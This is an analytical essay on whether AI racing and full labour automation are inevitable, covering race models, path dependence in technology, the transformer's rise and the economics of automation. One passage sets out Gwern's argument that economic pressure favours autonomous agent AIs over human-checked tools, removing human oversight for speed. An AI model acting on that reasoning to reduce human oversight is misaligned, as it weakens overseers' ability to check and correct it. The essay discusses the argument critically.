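Suppose two competitors, A and B, each choose whether to race or pause. If B pauses, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by pausing. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by pausing. A therefore does better by racing in either case, and so does B. Both race and get 1 each, although they would have gotten 3 each if both had paused. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and the strongest economic arguments for an inevitable AI race have this form.

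*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) applies a formal version of the argument to states. Each state's security equals its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's, so a state that slows down for safety loses security if its rival keeps going. The conclusion that states will cut safety to the minimum follows from this formula, but the formula has no term for the harm a catastrophe would do. The justification is that defeat by a rival is an immediate risk, while loss of control over AI is a future one. Governments may well think that way, but the predicted race depends on this assumption about their priorities.

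Now suppose that whoever races alone can expect to lose 2, through a penalty or an accident. Racing alone is then worth only 2, less than the 3 from pausing together, so neither side gains by breaking a mutual pause. A mutual race is also stable, because a side that stops alone still gets 0 instead of 1. Which outcome the players reach depends on what each expects the other to do.

We can calculate how much trust they need. Let *p* be the probability that B pauses, and *x* the expected loss from racing alone. A gets 3*p* on average by pausing and (4 − *x*)*p* + (1 − *p*) by racing. Pausing is better when

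*p* > 1/*x*

With an expected loss of 2, A should pause if B is more likely than not to pause too. With an expected loss of 4, A breaks even if there is a 25% chance that B pauses. Verification matters because the expected loss is the size of the penalty multiplied by the chance of getting caught. An expected loss of 2 could be a penalty of 4 with a 50% chance of getting caught, or a penalty of 20 with a 10% chance.

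The case for pausing depends on who suffers the accident. If a racer lost 2 even when the other side raced too, racing against a racer would yield −1, and pausing would be better in every case. This assumes that pausing protects the side that pauses. If a catastrophe would hit both sides, a state that pauses still faces the risk its rival creates, so it has less reason to pause alone.

### The number of rivals and what they know

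The classic model of an AI race is in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal publication 2016). In it, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. When *e* is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

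Suppose nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing to a rival is worth *s* × *e*. The cost is an extra ε of risk in the 1/*n* of cases in which it would have won anyway. The gain and the cost balance when

*s* = µ/(*en*)

or at full safety if that comes to more than 1. More teams and more enmity therefore mean less safety. The formulas for better-informed teams are longer. With µ set to 2, which means that capability can vary by twice as much as a team could gain by dropping all its precautions, they give these chances of disaster:

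| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Armstrong and colleagues did not expect to find that information about teams' capabilities makes the race more dangerous. A team that knows it is weak, or knows that a rival is close behind, has a reason to cut corners. They also found that extra teams, which usually add danger, make the race safer when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. The winner is then less likely to be one of the weak teams that take risks.

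Other work on the number of firms agrees with the main result. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a 2026 model by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn in which dividing an industry's resources among more firms shifts those resources towards speed.

The Armstrong model assumes that no team can stay out of the race and that somebody always builds the AI, so it can't show that a race is inevitable. It does show that the danger of a race varies a great deal with things people can change. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams merge, share discoveries and build trust. In the model, halving the enmity among five teams that know everything about each other cuts the chance of disaster from 67% to 45%.

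### When rivals can respond

In the Armstrong model each team chooses once, but in Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) two firms can speed up, slow down or stop at any time, and can react to each other. A safety threshold, which represents factors such as the state of safety research, rises at a steady speed *g* that is slower than a firm's top development speed. Whenever the leading firm is above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. "Pacing" means developing only as fast as the threshold rises.

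Each firm's profits grow at a rate α with its own capability and shrink at a rate β with its rival's. Let λ be the effective hazard, the constant rate of disaster that would make racing from the threshold exactly as valuable as it is under the actual, possibly rising, risk. Fudenberg and Koh find three cases:

- If λ is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), racing is stable and permanent pacing is not.
- If λ is between that value and (1 − *g*)α, both are stable.
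- If λ is higher still, pacing is stable, but a race in which both firms always go at full speed is not.

In one of their examples α is 2, β is 1 and *g* is one half, which puts the cutoffs at 0.5 and 1, and the hazard is 0.9. If the firms start level at the threshold, each would get 0.40 by pacing together and 0.345 by racing, in units of its initial rate of profit. If one firm has a small lead and slows down but its rival never does, the leader gets 0.340, slightly less than the 0.345 it would get by racing from the start. If the rival also slows down after catching up, the formulas give the leader 0.370. As in the two-player game with a penalty, each side does better by slowing down if the other will too.

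Below the lower cutoff, both firms profit more from racing than they would from pacing, so they aren't trapped. The public could still be much worse off, because the only cost of a disaster in the model is the firms' lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would find it easier to pace if they took some account of the harm to everyone else.

They also find that openness discourages cheating in their model, because a rival can react to what it sees. If a firm can hide its progress until it releases a product, it can build a lead before its rival responds, which makes cheating more attractive. In the Armstrong model, by contrast, knowing about a close rival only gives a team a reason to take more risks. Real AI companies can change course every month, so the newer result seems more relevant to them, at least until one is so close to a decisive win that its rivals would have no time to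 react.

### A catastrophe worse than losing

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, revise the Armstrong model in another way. Armstrong and colleagues valued a disaster at 0, the same as losing to a bitter enemy (full enmity in the model). Roussel and colleagues let the harm from a catastrophe be any multiple of the value of a safe victory. They consider two states that choose between pausing and racing towards superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans in nearly every economically relevant domain. They assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, based on surveys of researchers.

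Suppose the states are equally capable and the winner takes everything. With little uncertainty about what superintelligence requires, a state that races alone raises its chance of winning from 50% to 82%. The formulas then give these results:

| Cost of a catastrophe, as a multiple of a safe victory | What the two states do |
|---|---|
| Below 1.6 | Both race |
| 1.6 to 8.9 | Each pauses if it expects the other to pause, and races otherwise |
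| Above 8.9 | Both pause |

If the winner takes only 70% of the advantage, the two boundaries fall to 0.8 and 5.9. More uncertainty about the technology also lowers them, because racing is then less likely to secure a win.

When one state is well ahead, it may be willing to pause while its rival races. If the leader would win 95% of the time when both sides behaved alike, it would pause whatever its rival did, but the rival would race unless a catastrophe would be at least 3.9 times as bad as a victory would be good. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested a similar choice with pairs of people, who repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development without knowing when the game would end. It found that falling behind drove players towards unsafe development. This suggests that the laggard's temptation to race isn't just a product of the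 mathematics, although a laboratory game can't show what a government would do.

Roussel and colleagues conclude that a moratorium can be in a state's own interest, and that the perceived cost of a catastrophe is rising. Both conclusions warrant caution because the paper hasn't been peer reviewed and two of the researchers work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence. Their model also assumes that when both states pause, one of them still ends up with a perfectly safe superintelligence, so it compares fast, risky development with slower, safe development. A pause that might never produce a safe system would be worth less. They infer perceptions mostly from open letters, polls and new safety institutes, which are weak evidence of what a government would give up to avoid a catastrophe.

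Still, the paper argues that self-interest does not always favour racing. Whether it does depends on how bad the rivals think a catastrophe would be, how likely they think it is, and how much the winner gets.

### Changing the payoffs

All of these models take the rewards and penalties as given, but governments set many of them. A law that made AI companies pay for the harm they do to outsiders would give them more to lose from a disaster, which favours pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Inspectors who can see unreleased systems would make it harder to cheat. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* divides the incentive to race into impatience for profits, the harm that falls on others, and the contest with rivals. Liability would reduce the incentive that comes from harm to others, and an agreement would reduce the one that comes from rivalry, but an impatient company would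 still have a reason to hurry.

A national government can change the payoffs for all the companies in its territory by binding them to the same rules, but no comparable authority can do this for rival states. Kulveit's point that humanity could become better coordinated is relevant to this gap. He thinks civilization is already moving towards acting on its intentions. In practice, he expects people who build coordination tools and AI that empowers humans to race against people who are trying to make human labour worthless.

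Modern states are a loose precedent for cooperation among competitors. Each consists of millions of people with competing interests, but it can raise taxes, sign treaties and ban products. Lords once fought private wars over disputes that courts now settle. If groups of that size can learn to act together, it would be rash to assume that larger ones never will.

But the precedent also counts against Kulveit. The sociologist Charles Tilly argued that European states grew strong largely because they had to fight each other. Humanity has no outside enemy to force it to unite. A shared danger might unite it instead, which is roughly what happens in Roussel and colleagues' model when a catastrophe would be harmful enough. But that might not happen in time, and one commenter told Kulveit that the people building coordination tools had almost no chance of winning the race he described.

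AI might speed up coordination. Kulveit points out that Barnett suggested something like this in 2023, when he wrote that people could use AI to foresee a bad outcome and ask how to avoid it, though he also gave reasons they might fail. The possibility is speculative, but if it happened, AI could weaken the competitive pressure that is supposed to make it inevitable. The Mechanize essay doesn't discuss this.

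Jedlička makes a related criticism of "gradual disempowerment", a 2025 scenario Kulveit co-wrote in which AI slowly displaces people from the economy, culture and politics. He objects that the scenario includes feedback that makes things worse but none that slows the process, so society slides towards catastrophe "without meaningful opposition". If he is right, even some critics of determinism have underestimated how much people react when they see what is coming.

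### Large prizes and hidden cheating

Determinists can accept that rules alter payoffs and still argue that the rules will fail in the case that matters. If racing alone in the earlier two-player game were worth 10 instead of 4, an expected penalty of 2 would leave 8, and racing would again be the best choice whatever the other side did. To make a mutual pause stable, the expected penalty would have to be at least 7. If inspectors caught only one cheat in ten, the penalty itself would have to be at least 70. A winner with a decisive military advantage might also be able to refuse the penalty.

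Fudenberg and Koh's model supports part of this reply. When the hazard is below their lower cutoff, even the threat of a future race can't sustain permanent pacing, because each firm can guarantee itself the payoff from racing. In the middle range, firms can sustain pacing only if they detect cheating soon enough. In their example, with a constant hazard above the threshold, lowering the hazard from 0.9 to 0.6 shortens the longest tolerable detection delay by about 86%. So rivals who think the danger is moderate need much faster detection than rivals who think it is severe.

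A race may also make detection harder. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that racing promotes secrecy and makes it harder for the United States and China to cooperate on safety research. Officials might then accept a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative was falling behind.

This reply is strong, but it applies only to technologies that offer a large advantage quickly and are easy to pursue in secret. Barnett and colleagues believe that full automation offers an overwhelming advantage. But if its military benefits come slowly, as Ding and Dafoe's account of electricity suggests, a state that discovers cheating may have years to respond.

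Disagreement about the danger is harder to deal with. In the original game, suppose A expects an accident to reduce a lone racer's payoff by 2, but B expects it to reduce the payoff by only 0.5. B then values racing alone at 3.5 and races. A, who knows this, gets 0 by pausing and 1 by racing, so A races too, however seriously A takes the risk. An agreement that relies on fear of accidents therefore fails if any member isn't worried enough. Penalties from others can restrain even a rival who thinks the technology is safe, if someone can detect cheating.

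## Could AI have developed along a different path?

Competition can only select among technologies that people have already developed. If AI's development was path-dependent, as the choice of railway gauges was, today's systems are one of several outcomes that physics and economics allowed.

Events can change when a technology arrives or what form it takes. A company that starts work two years early changes the timing, but it changes the form only if people end up with something different from what they would otherwise have had. Mechanize's founders can accept that events greatly affect timing, since they hope to affect it themselves, but they can accept less influence on form, which they consider roughly fixed.

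### Arthur's model

The economist W. Brian Arthur described the standard model of path dependence in a working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), and published it as *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). In the model, two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an old one. Buyers arrive one at a time in random order, and each must pick one and keep it. Half have a natural preference for A and half for B. Each technology becomes more valuable as more people adopt it, perhaps because engineers learn from experience or users benefit from having what others have.

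Suppose buyers get 4 more units of value from the technology they prefer, and each earlier adoption of a technology adds 1 unit to its value. Buyers follow their own taste, even when the two technologies offer equal value, until the other technology leads by five adoptions. The lead then outweighs the preference, so everyone chooses the leader, its lead keeps growing, and the market is locked in.

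Until then, each buyer is equally likely to move the lead up or down by 1. If the lead is *d*, its square will next be either (*d* + 1)² or (*d* − 1)², which average *d*² + 1, so the square grows by an average of 1 per adoption. Lock-in happens when the lead reaches 5 and its square is 25, so it takes an average of 25 adoptions.

An observer who knows the buyers' tastes but not the order in which they will arrive can predict that one technology will take the whole market, but not which one. The first buyer alone shifts the odds from 50:50 to 60:40. Luck matters less if most buyers prefer the same technology. A formula in *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* gives these chances for the same example:

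| Share of buyers who prefer A | Chance that A takes the market |
|---|---|
| 50% | 50% |
| 55% | 73% |
| 60% | 88% |
| 75% | 99.6% |

So a path-dependent process can still have a nearly certain outcome. A determinist about AI could accept Arthur's model and argue that one design was so much more attractive than the others that the order of events hardly mattered.

The model also shows why timing matters for policy. When A has just taken a lead of five, a subsidy of slightly more than 1 unit will bring the buyers who prefer B back to it, but the subsidy must be more than 26 units once A leads by 30. Arthur concluded that small subsidies can't revive a technology that has lost, while large ones may drive out the one that won.

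Some technologies don't lock in. Hydroelectric power gets more expensive as builders run out of good dam sites, which leaves room for competitors. Two technologies can also share a market if the gains from experience level off.

### Can the worse technology win?

Neither technology is better for everyone in that example, but Arthur gave another in which one technology is. All the buyers have the same tastes. A is worth 10 units at first and gains 1 unit for every ten adoptions, while B is worth only 4 at first but gains 3 for every ten. Each buyer picks A because it is worth more at the time. After 90 adoptions A is worth 19 units, but B would have been worth 31 if the buyers had adopted it instead.

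Puffert's *Path Dependence* describes an objection by the economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis. They argue that an owner of B who saw its promise could sell it at a loss until it caught up. In Arthur's example, this would cost about 63 units across the first 20 buyers. After 90 adoptions, B would be worth 31 units to a buyer and an unused A only 10, so the owner could recover the loss from a few customers. Liebowitz and Margolis therefore expect a bad choice to last only when correcting it would cost more than the benefit. Puffert replies that people often can't foresee a new technology's later payoffs, and the market may lock into one technology before anyone learns them.

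Their best-known dispute is about the QWERTY keyboard. In 1985 the economic historian Paul David argued that QWERTY had won largely by chance. Its designer wanted to stop an early typewriter from jamming, and typing schools happened to teach eight-finger touch typing on QWERTY first. Offices then bought QWERTY machines because they could hire people trained on them, and people learned QWERTY because offices had the machines. The Dvorak keyboard of the 1930s never gained more than a small following, although some experiments suggested it was much faster.

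Liebowitz and Margolis showed in 1990 that those experiments were dubious. They cited ergonomic studies in which Dvorak was at most 2 to 6% more efficient, and argued that retraining typists would never recoup its cost. But they didn't answer David's account of how QWERTY became the standard. They suggested that manufacturers could have taught typing on rival keyboards, but gave no evidence that any did so at the time.

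David could be right about how the keyboard won even if Liebowitz and Margolis are right that it did little harm. This matters for AI because an efficient outcome can still be worth arguing about. Puffert points out that path dependence can decide which firms profit and which fail, even when it doesn't change total wealth.

Nuclear power is a more serious case. Most nuclear power stations use light-water reactors, which are cooled with ordinary water. Cowan (1990), in *Nuclear Power Reactors*, says this design is considered inferior to others. The US Navy adopted it early for submarines and spent heavily on developing it, so it had a large head start when a civilian market appeared and was entrenched by the time its rivals were ready.

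Such cases are hard to prove because nobody developed the losing technology as far as the winner. Arthur suggests that steam cars might have been better than petrol cars, partly because a 1970 NASA study concluded that a steam engine could weigh about the same and cost no more to fuel. But engineers have improved real petrol cars for over a century, and the NASA engine was only a design. The same problem affects any claim about the AI systems researchers might have built instead.

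### Who decides what counts as better

In Arthur's model, buyers know what each technology is for. The sociologists Pinch and Bijker, in *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts* (1984), studied a case in which buyers disagreed about this. Nineteenth-century sports cyclists, tourists, women and elderly men wanted different things from a bicycle, and manufacturers tried many designs to satisfy them. Pinch and Bijker call this openness interpretative flexibility and the process that ends it closure. Rosen, in *The Social Construction of Mountain Bikes*, says the bicycle took nineteen years to settle into its standard form, with low wheels, a chain driving the rear wheel, a diamond-shaped frame and air-filled tyres.

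In *From Deterministic Dynamos to Seamless-Web Systems*, the historian of technology Thomas Hughes (1991) concludes from their work that there was no single best bicycle, and that the relative power of the groups determined which designs survived. The bicycle may not be the best example, though, because people all over the world have ridden much the same design for more than a century, which suggests that it suits most riders well.

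Hughes's own research on electricity is better evidence that politics can determine a technology's form. From 1882 Parliament passed laws that kept British electricity suppliers within the boundaries of local governments, which wanted to be able to regulate or buy them. Early in the twentieth century, greater London had 65 electrical utilities and 70 generating stations, which supplied electricity at ten frequencies. Chicago had one system with a few large power stations, and its electricity was much cheaper. British engineers knew how to build a system like Chicago's and complained about the old boundaries.

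In 1926 Parliament created a board to build a national grid, so politics delayed the more efficient system by decades but did not prevent it. Viewed over a century, the case supports the determinists, but the forty years in which Londoners paid more for less electricity support Hughes's claim in American Heritage's *We Get the Technology We Deserve* that history shows people can tame technology.

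### Momentum

*Momentum*, an essay on the philosopher Andrew Feenberg's website, explains Hughes's theory of why technologies can seem beyond anyone's control. As a large technical system grows, companies build equipment for it, workers train to run it, and managers bring suppliers and other outside influences under their control. Changing course becomes expensive, and organisations shaped by the first decisions stop exploring alternatives. Americans chose private cars, then built distant suburbs and tore up their tramlines, so now they need cars. People can shape a young system fairly easily, but this gets harder as the system matures and starts to shape how they live.

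One of the essay's own examples shows that momentum can be overcome. The essay says the power industry still builds huge central generators although solar power is proving efficient, but Drago reports that renewable energy now competes with fossil fuels on cost and makes up close to half of electricity production.

If Hughes is right, technocalvinism could be false when a technology is new and closer to true later. Whether AI's future is "already written" would then depend partly on how much momentum AI has. Neural networks, programs that learn by adjusting the strengths of connections between simple units, date from the 1950s. The industry that trains very large ones has existed only since about 2020, so it may still be relatively easy to steer, though money can build momentum quickly.

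### Evidence for a forced path

The strongest evidence that AI was heading in one direction is the success of methods that use more computation. In his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", the computer scientist Rich Sutton argued that general methods that can use growing amounts of computation eventually beat methods that rely on researchers' knowledge. He gave examples from chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In each field, systems built on what researchers knew about the subject lost to systems that used search or learning on faster computers.

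Sutton's bitter lesson makes it unlikely that researchers could have reached today's capabilities mainly by writing rules by hand. It is a weaker guide to which general method would succeed, because very different technologies confirm it. The chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 examined around 200 million positions a second, while speech recognisers learned statistical patterns from recordings.

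Backpropagation, the method for working out how to adjust a neural network's connections to reduce its errors, is a good example of convergence. Seppo Linnainmaa published the underlying calculation in 1970, and Paul Werbos proposed using it for neural networks in 1974. David Parker and Yann LeCun each developed versions in the 1980s, before David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made it famous in 1986. If any one of them had not worked on it, the field would probably still have got the method. But the idea alone was not enough, since neural networks didn't take over computer vision until 2012.

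Mechanize's founders would say that computing power was what was missing, and they estimate there wasn't enough for GPT-4 until around 2020. But how much computing power a model needs depends on its design. GPT-4 is a transformer, a kind of neural network that can process all the words in a passage at once during training. Recurrent networks, which came before transformers, had to process them one at a time.

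In "On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI" (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues measured how much more efficient transformers were than the recurrent networks they replaced. An earlier study had estimated that better algorithms cut the computation needed to reach a given performance by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues could account for a factor of about 6,900, most of which came from the switch to transformers. The transformer's advantage grew with the amount of computation used.

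This weakens the founders' example, because 2020 is the right date only if somebody had already invented the transformer. With recurrent networks, GPT-4 would have needed far more computing power and might have come years later. But the same finding can also support determinism. If a design's advantage grows with computation, researchers have more reason to look for it as computation gets cheaper, and they will find it easier to recognise.

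Rival laboratories also tend to catch up quickly. In September 2024, OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, in January 2025. In October 2025, the research institute Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trailed the best models overall by an average of about three months.

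Once a direction is clear, losing any one laboratory would probably delay the field by only months. This doesn't show that the laboratories would have found the same direction separately, because they read the same papers, hire each other's staff, use similar chips and learn from each other's releases what is possible. Similarly, in Arthur's model, all buyers choose the same technology after lock-in, whichever one won.

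Some determinists think the particular design doesn't matter. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) describes the inventor Ray Kurzweil's argument that each technology eventually levels off but another takes over, so progress as a whole keeps accelerating. On this view, something else would have taken the transformer's place. Fisher and Severini argue that disputes about whether AI will transform society rest more on people's views of history than on technical facts. They also give a reason to be careful about extrapolating long trends. In the early 1900s, the historian Henry Adams predicted from the growth of coal mining that technological progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

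### The hardware lottery

In 2020 the computer scientist Sara Hooker used the term "hardware lottery" for cases where a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, whether or not it is better than its rivals. Neural networks are her main example. They require many simple multiplications that a computer can do at the same time, and the ordinary processors of the 1980s and 1990s were bad at this. Graphics chips were good at it because video games need the same kind of arithmetic to draw millions of pixels. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton trained AlexNet, the network that won over computer vision researchers, on two graphics cards made for gamers.

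Gaming probably had a large effect on when neural networks took off. Before 2012, few other customers would have paid for cheap parallel chips by the million, so without gamers the takeoff might have come years later. But chipmakers also had other reasons to develop parallel chips. In the mid-2000s they found that they could no longer make single processors much faster without overheating them, and scientists wanted parallel chips for simulations. Still, gamers paid for most of the early development, much as the US Navy paid for the light-water reactor.

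Graphics chips may also have influenced which neural networks succeeded. They are best at large blocks of identical arithmetic, which helps transformers and hurts networks that work step by step or with many small, irregular operations. Capsule networks, which Hinton's group proposed in 2017 as a better way to recognise objects, ran poorly on existing chips, and few people use them now. Chipmakers then began designing hardware specifically for neural networks, which made designs that need different hardware even less attractive. This is the kind of increasing return in Arthur's model. But nobody has shown that capsule networks or any other neglected design would have done as well as transformers with the same investment, so the chips' effect on the form of AI is plausible but unproven.

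Transformers have dominated since. *Why I think strong general AI is coming soon* notes that GPT-1, GPT-2 and GPT-3 have effectively the same architecture at different sizes, and that rival models such as Gopher, Minerva and Chinchilla are also transformers. This dominance could mean that the transformer is the best design, or that the field has become locked into using it.

AI researchers have often abandoned a leading method when a better one appeared. In translation, for example, they dropped recurrent networks within a few years of the transformer's arrival. Testing a new design was cheap then, and shared tests quickly showed whether it worked. This fits Liebowitz and Margolis's view that people who can see a better option will move to it. Switching may be harder now. If a design's advantage appears only at large scale, as Gundlach and colleagues found for the transformer, a small experiment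 can miss it, and few organisations can afford a large one. A design that would beat the transformer at large scale could therefore look worse in every test its inventors can pay for.

### Three decisions

Drago argues that AI's recent history depended on choices that weren't commercially obvious. He names Google's publication of the transformer, the donations that founded OpenAI, and OpenAI's release of ChatGPT. He thinks these choices accelerated AI well before it was economically viable and brought general intelligence decades closer.

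Google researchers published the transformer in June 2017, and OpenAI used it for GPT-1 a year later. If Google had kept it secret, OpenAI would have needed another design, but much of the idea was already public. In 2014, researchers in Montreal had published the attention mechanism, which lets a network weigh how relevant words are to each other. A month before Google's paper, Facebook researchers published a translation system that also used attention and processed words in parallel. Another team would probably have developed something like the transformer eventually, so publication probably sped this up by a few years at most. Secrecy would also have been unusual, since AI laboratories published most of their research then and would have struggled to hire people otherwise.

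Its effect on form is less certain. Without the transformer, the field might have spent longer improving other networks. In 2023 Albert Gu and Tri Dao reported that Mamba, a newer design that reads text in sequence, performed as well as transformers twice its size. But they drew on years of experience with transformers, and they tested models with only up to about 3 billion adjustable connections, far smaller than the leading systems. Even if the field had chosen such a design, people might hardly have noticed, because a different network trained on the same text could behave similarly.

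The donations to OpenAI more plausibly changed both the timing and the form of AI development. Drago says that wealthy donors gave OpenAI a billion dollars without expecting a return. They pledged that much in 2015, but OpenAI later said it had received only about $135 million in donations. That money supported the laboratory until it turned to investors in 2019, and so paid for GPT-1 and GPT-2. Without it, somebody else would have had to bet on large models that predict the next word.

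Google was the obvious candidate to develop language models that could write, because it had the computers and had invented the transformer. But its best-known early language model, BERT, learned to fill in missing words and was more useful for understanding searches than for writing. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, was best known for systems that learned by playing games, and OpenAI also spent much of its early effort on games. If those projects had remained the main route to general AI, the leading systems might have learned mostly from trial and error in simulated worlds and much less from human writing. They could have been harder to talk to and might have raised different safety problems.

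It is hard to judge how likely this was. Google researchers were already training larger language models by 2019, and text was plentiful and cheap, so somebody would probably have noticed how well these models improved with size. The donations may have brought that discovery forward by a year or two. Without them, AI would have taken a lastingly different form only if another kind of AI had built up enough momentum during that time to stay ahead.

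ChatGPT had less effect on the underlying technology than people might expect from its fame. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released ChatGPT that November, so it didn't build GPT-4 because of ChatGPT's success. Google had announced LaMDA, a conversational model, in 2021, and another company could have released a popular chatbot within a year or so. But most people at OpenAI didn't expect ChatGPT to succeed, according to Drago, and its success started the investment boom. Without ChatGPT, the investment and the larger models it paid for would probably have been delayed by about as long as another company took to release a popular chatbot. ChatGPT mostly changed the form of AI products, because companies rushed to copy a chatbot that answers anyone's questions on any subject.

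Drago's evidence that these choices saved decades is that experts' forecasts of the time until general AI arrives have become ten times shorter since 2020. But forecasts also get shorter when people discover that a problem is easier than they thought. The three decisions were also connected, since OpenAI's donors paid for work on Google's transformer and that work led to ChatGPT, so the delays from removing each decision would overlap. A few years is a more defensible estimate of their combined effect, which is short on the scale of a century but about as long as the period from GPT-1 to GPT-4.

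## Is full automation of work the only possible end point?

If the decisions behind the transformer and ChatGPT shifted AI's timeline by only a few years, Mechanize's founders can argue that such events affect how we reach full automation but not whether we reach it. But even if machines become able to do every job, people may not use them in every job. People would also need something to live on after full automation, and the founders' own forecast for wages is bleak.

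### From assistant to replacement

Barnett and colleagues reach their conclusion in four steps:

1. Machines can in principle perform any task.
2. A system that needs no human will eventually be cheaper and faster than one that does.
3. Buyers will choose the cheaper and faster system, and competition will force others to follow.
4. So machines will take over whole jobs, whatever their developers intend.

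The founders use cleaning as an example. A cleaner with a vacuum or a robotic arm still has to be in the room, but a manufacturer could build a thousand robots that clean a thousand rooms at once with nobody present. The founders accept that AI will mostly assist people in the short run, because its abilities are limited. In the long run, they write, full replacements "will likely be far more competitive, making their creation inevitable". But if full replacements are only likely to be more competitive, it doesn't follow that their creation is inevitable.

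Gwern Branwen, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, had already made a more detailed case for the second step. A tool AI gives advice that a person checks and carries out, while an agent AI acts for itself. Gwern's economic argument uses Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. Suppose a person accounts for a share *h* of the time a process takes, and AI does the rest *s* times faster than before. The whole process then runs faster by a factor of

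1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*)

However large *s* becomes, the overall speedup can't exceed 1/*h*. If a human overseer takes up half the time of each financial trade, faster AI can at most double the system's speed. Removing the human step also saves proportionally more time as the AI gets faster. If *h* is one tenth, removing that step makes the process 11% faster when the AI runs at its original speed, but twelve times as fast when the AI is a hundred times faster.

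Gwern adds that agents learn better, because they can choose which data to study and which experiments to run. An agent can also limit itself to giving advice, so it should never do worse than a tool. But Gwern accepts that laws and fear of rare disasters "may slow or stop" the adoption of agents, and claims only that there will always be pressure to adopt them. The argument for replacing people is also weaker for those who set a system's goals than for those who approve its every step. A manager who spends an hour a week directing a thousand agents hardly slows them down, though a firm may not need many such managers.

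### What happened in chess

Chess is the standard example of a human-computer partnership that didn't last. In advanced chess, also called centaur chess, each player is a person working with a program. Gwern describes how grandmasters at first chose most of the moves themselves and used the program to catch blunders. By the early 2000s, players who weren't grandmasters were leaving most of the play to programs and winning by choosing well among several suggested moves. Around 2007, human errors, including mouse slips, increasingly decided games. People added a lot to the best programs for roughly a decade, and they now help mostly by preparing opening moves.

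Chess suits machines unusually well because the rules never change, the aim is clear and both players can see the whole board. A ward nurse's work has none of these features, so a machine may take much longer to overtake her. The founders can accept this argument, since it concerns only when automation will happen. But professional chess has survived even though programs have been far stronger than any human for years. Audiences still pay to watch people play, and nobody has replaced the world champion with a computer.

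### Work that machines could do but might not

*Discussion* (Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian, 2025) makes the same point about athletes, whose struggle and achievement are part of what spectators pay for. It comments on *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025), which presents an economic model of a world with artificial general intelligence (AGI). Restrepo defines AGI as knowing how to do all valuable work with a finite amount of computation. He thinks enough computation could make up even for a missing human touch. He asks whether a patient would really insist on a human therapist if a machine could emulate the world's best therapists and was available at any hour.

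Physical work may be harder to automate. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) notes that perception and movement, which people find easy, often take far more computation than mathematics. If the physical work an economy needs takes enough computation, people could keep doing it for a long time, or permanently if computing power stops growing.

In *The Turing Trap*, the economist Brynjolfsson (2022) reports that he and two colleagues looked at 950 occupations and found none in which machine learning could do every task. A radiologist, for example, has 26 tasks besides reading mammograms, such as comforting patients. But these findings are about the machine learning of several years ago, so they are weak evidence of what later systems will be able to do.

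Even if machines can do everything, firms may not use them for everything. Restrepo calls work a bottleneck if the economy can't keep growing without it, and supplementary otherwise. Energy production is probably a bottleneck, while crafts and hospitality may be supplementary. As computing power grows without limit, machines eventually do every kind of bottleneck work, because a fixed number of human workers would otherwise limit growth. People may still do some of that work alongside machines, and some supplementary work may be left entirely to people.

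If the computation needed to replace an hour of a potter's work could produce $60 of other goods, replacing potters who charge less than $60 an hour wastes computing power. In Restrepo's model, the value of a unit of computation levels off above zero, so building more computers doesn't remove this reason to keep employing potters. This is an exception to the claim that obstacles only delay automation, but it gives potters little security. The $60 is also a ceiling on their hourly wage, and it would fall if programmers found a way to do the work with less computation.

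Restrepo calls it an "intriguing possibility" that much of today's work may never be automated, a weaker claim than Fortune's (2026) report that he expects most human work to escape automation. His model therefore supports the founders' claim that growth will stop depending on people, but not their claim that machines will do virtually every job.

Cost could also delay automation that is already technically possible. Thompson and colleagues cite an analysis of computer vision tasks which found that employing people would remain cost-effective for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year. Halving every year for twenty years would reduce the cost by a factor of about a million. But Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about thirteenfold a year since 2023. At that rate, the same reduction would take less than six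 years. Epoch AI measured performance in mathematics, science and games of skill, however, and a bakery that wants to inspect its loaves by camera also has to pay for installation and maintenance.

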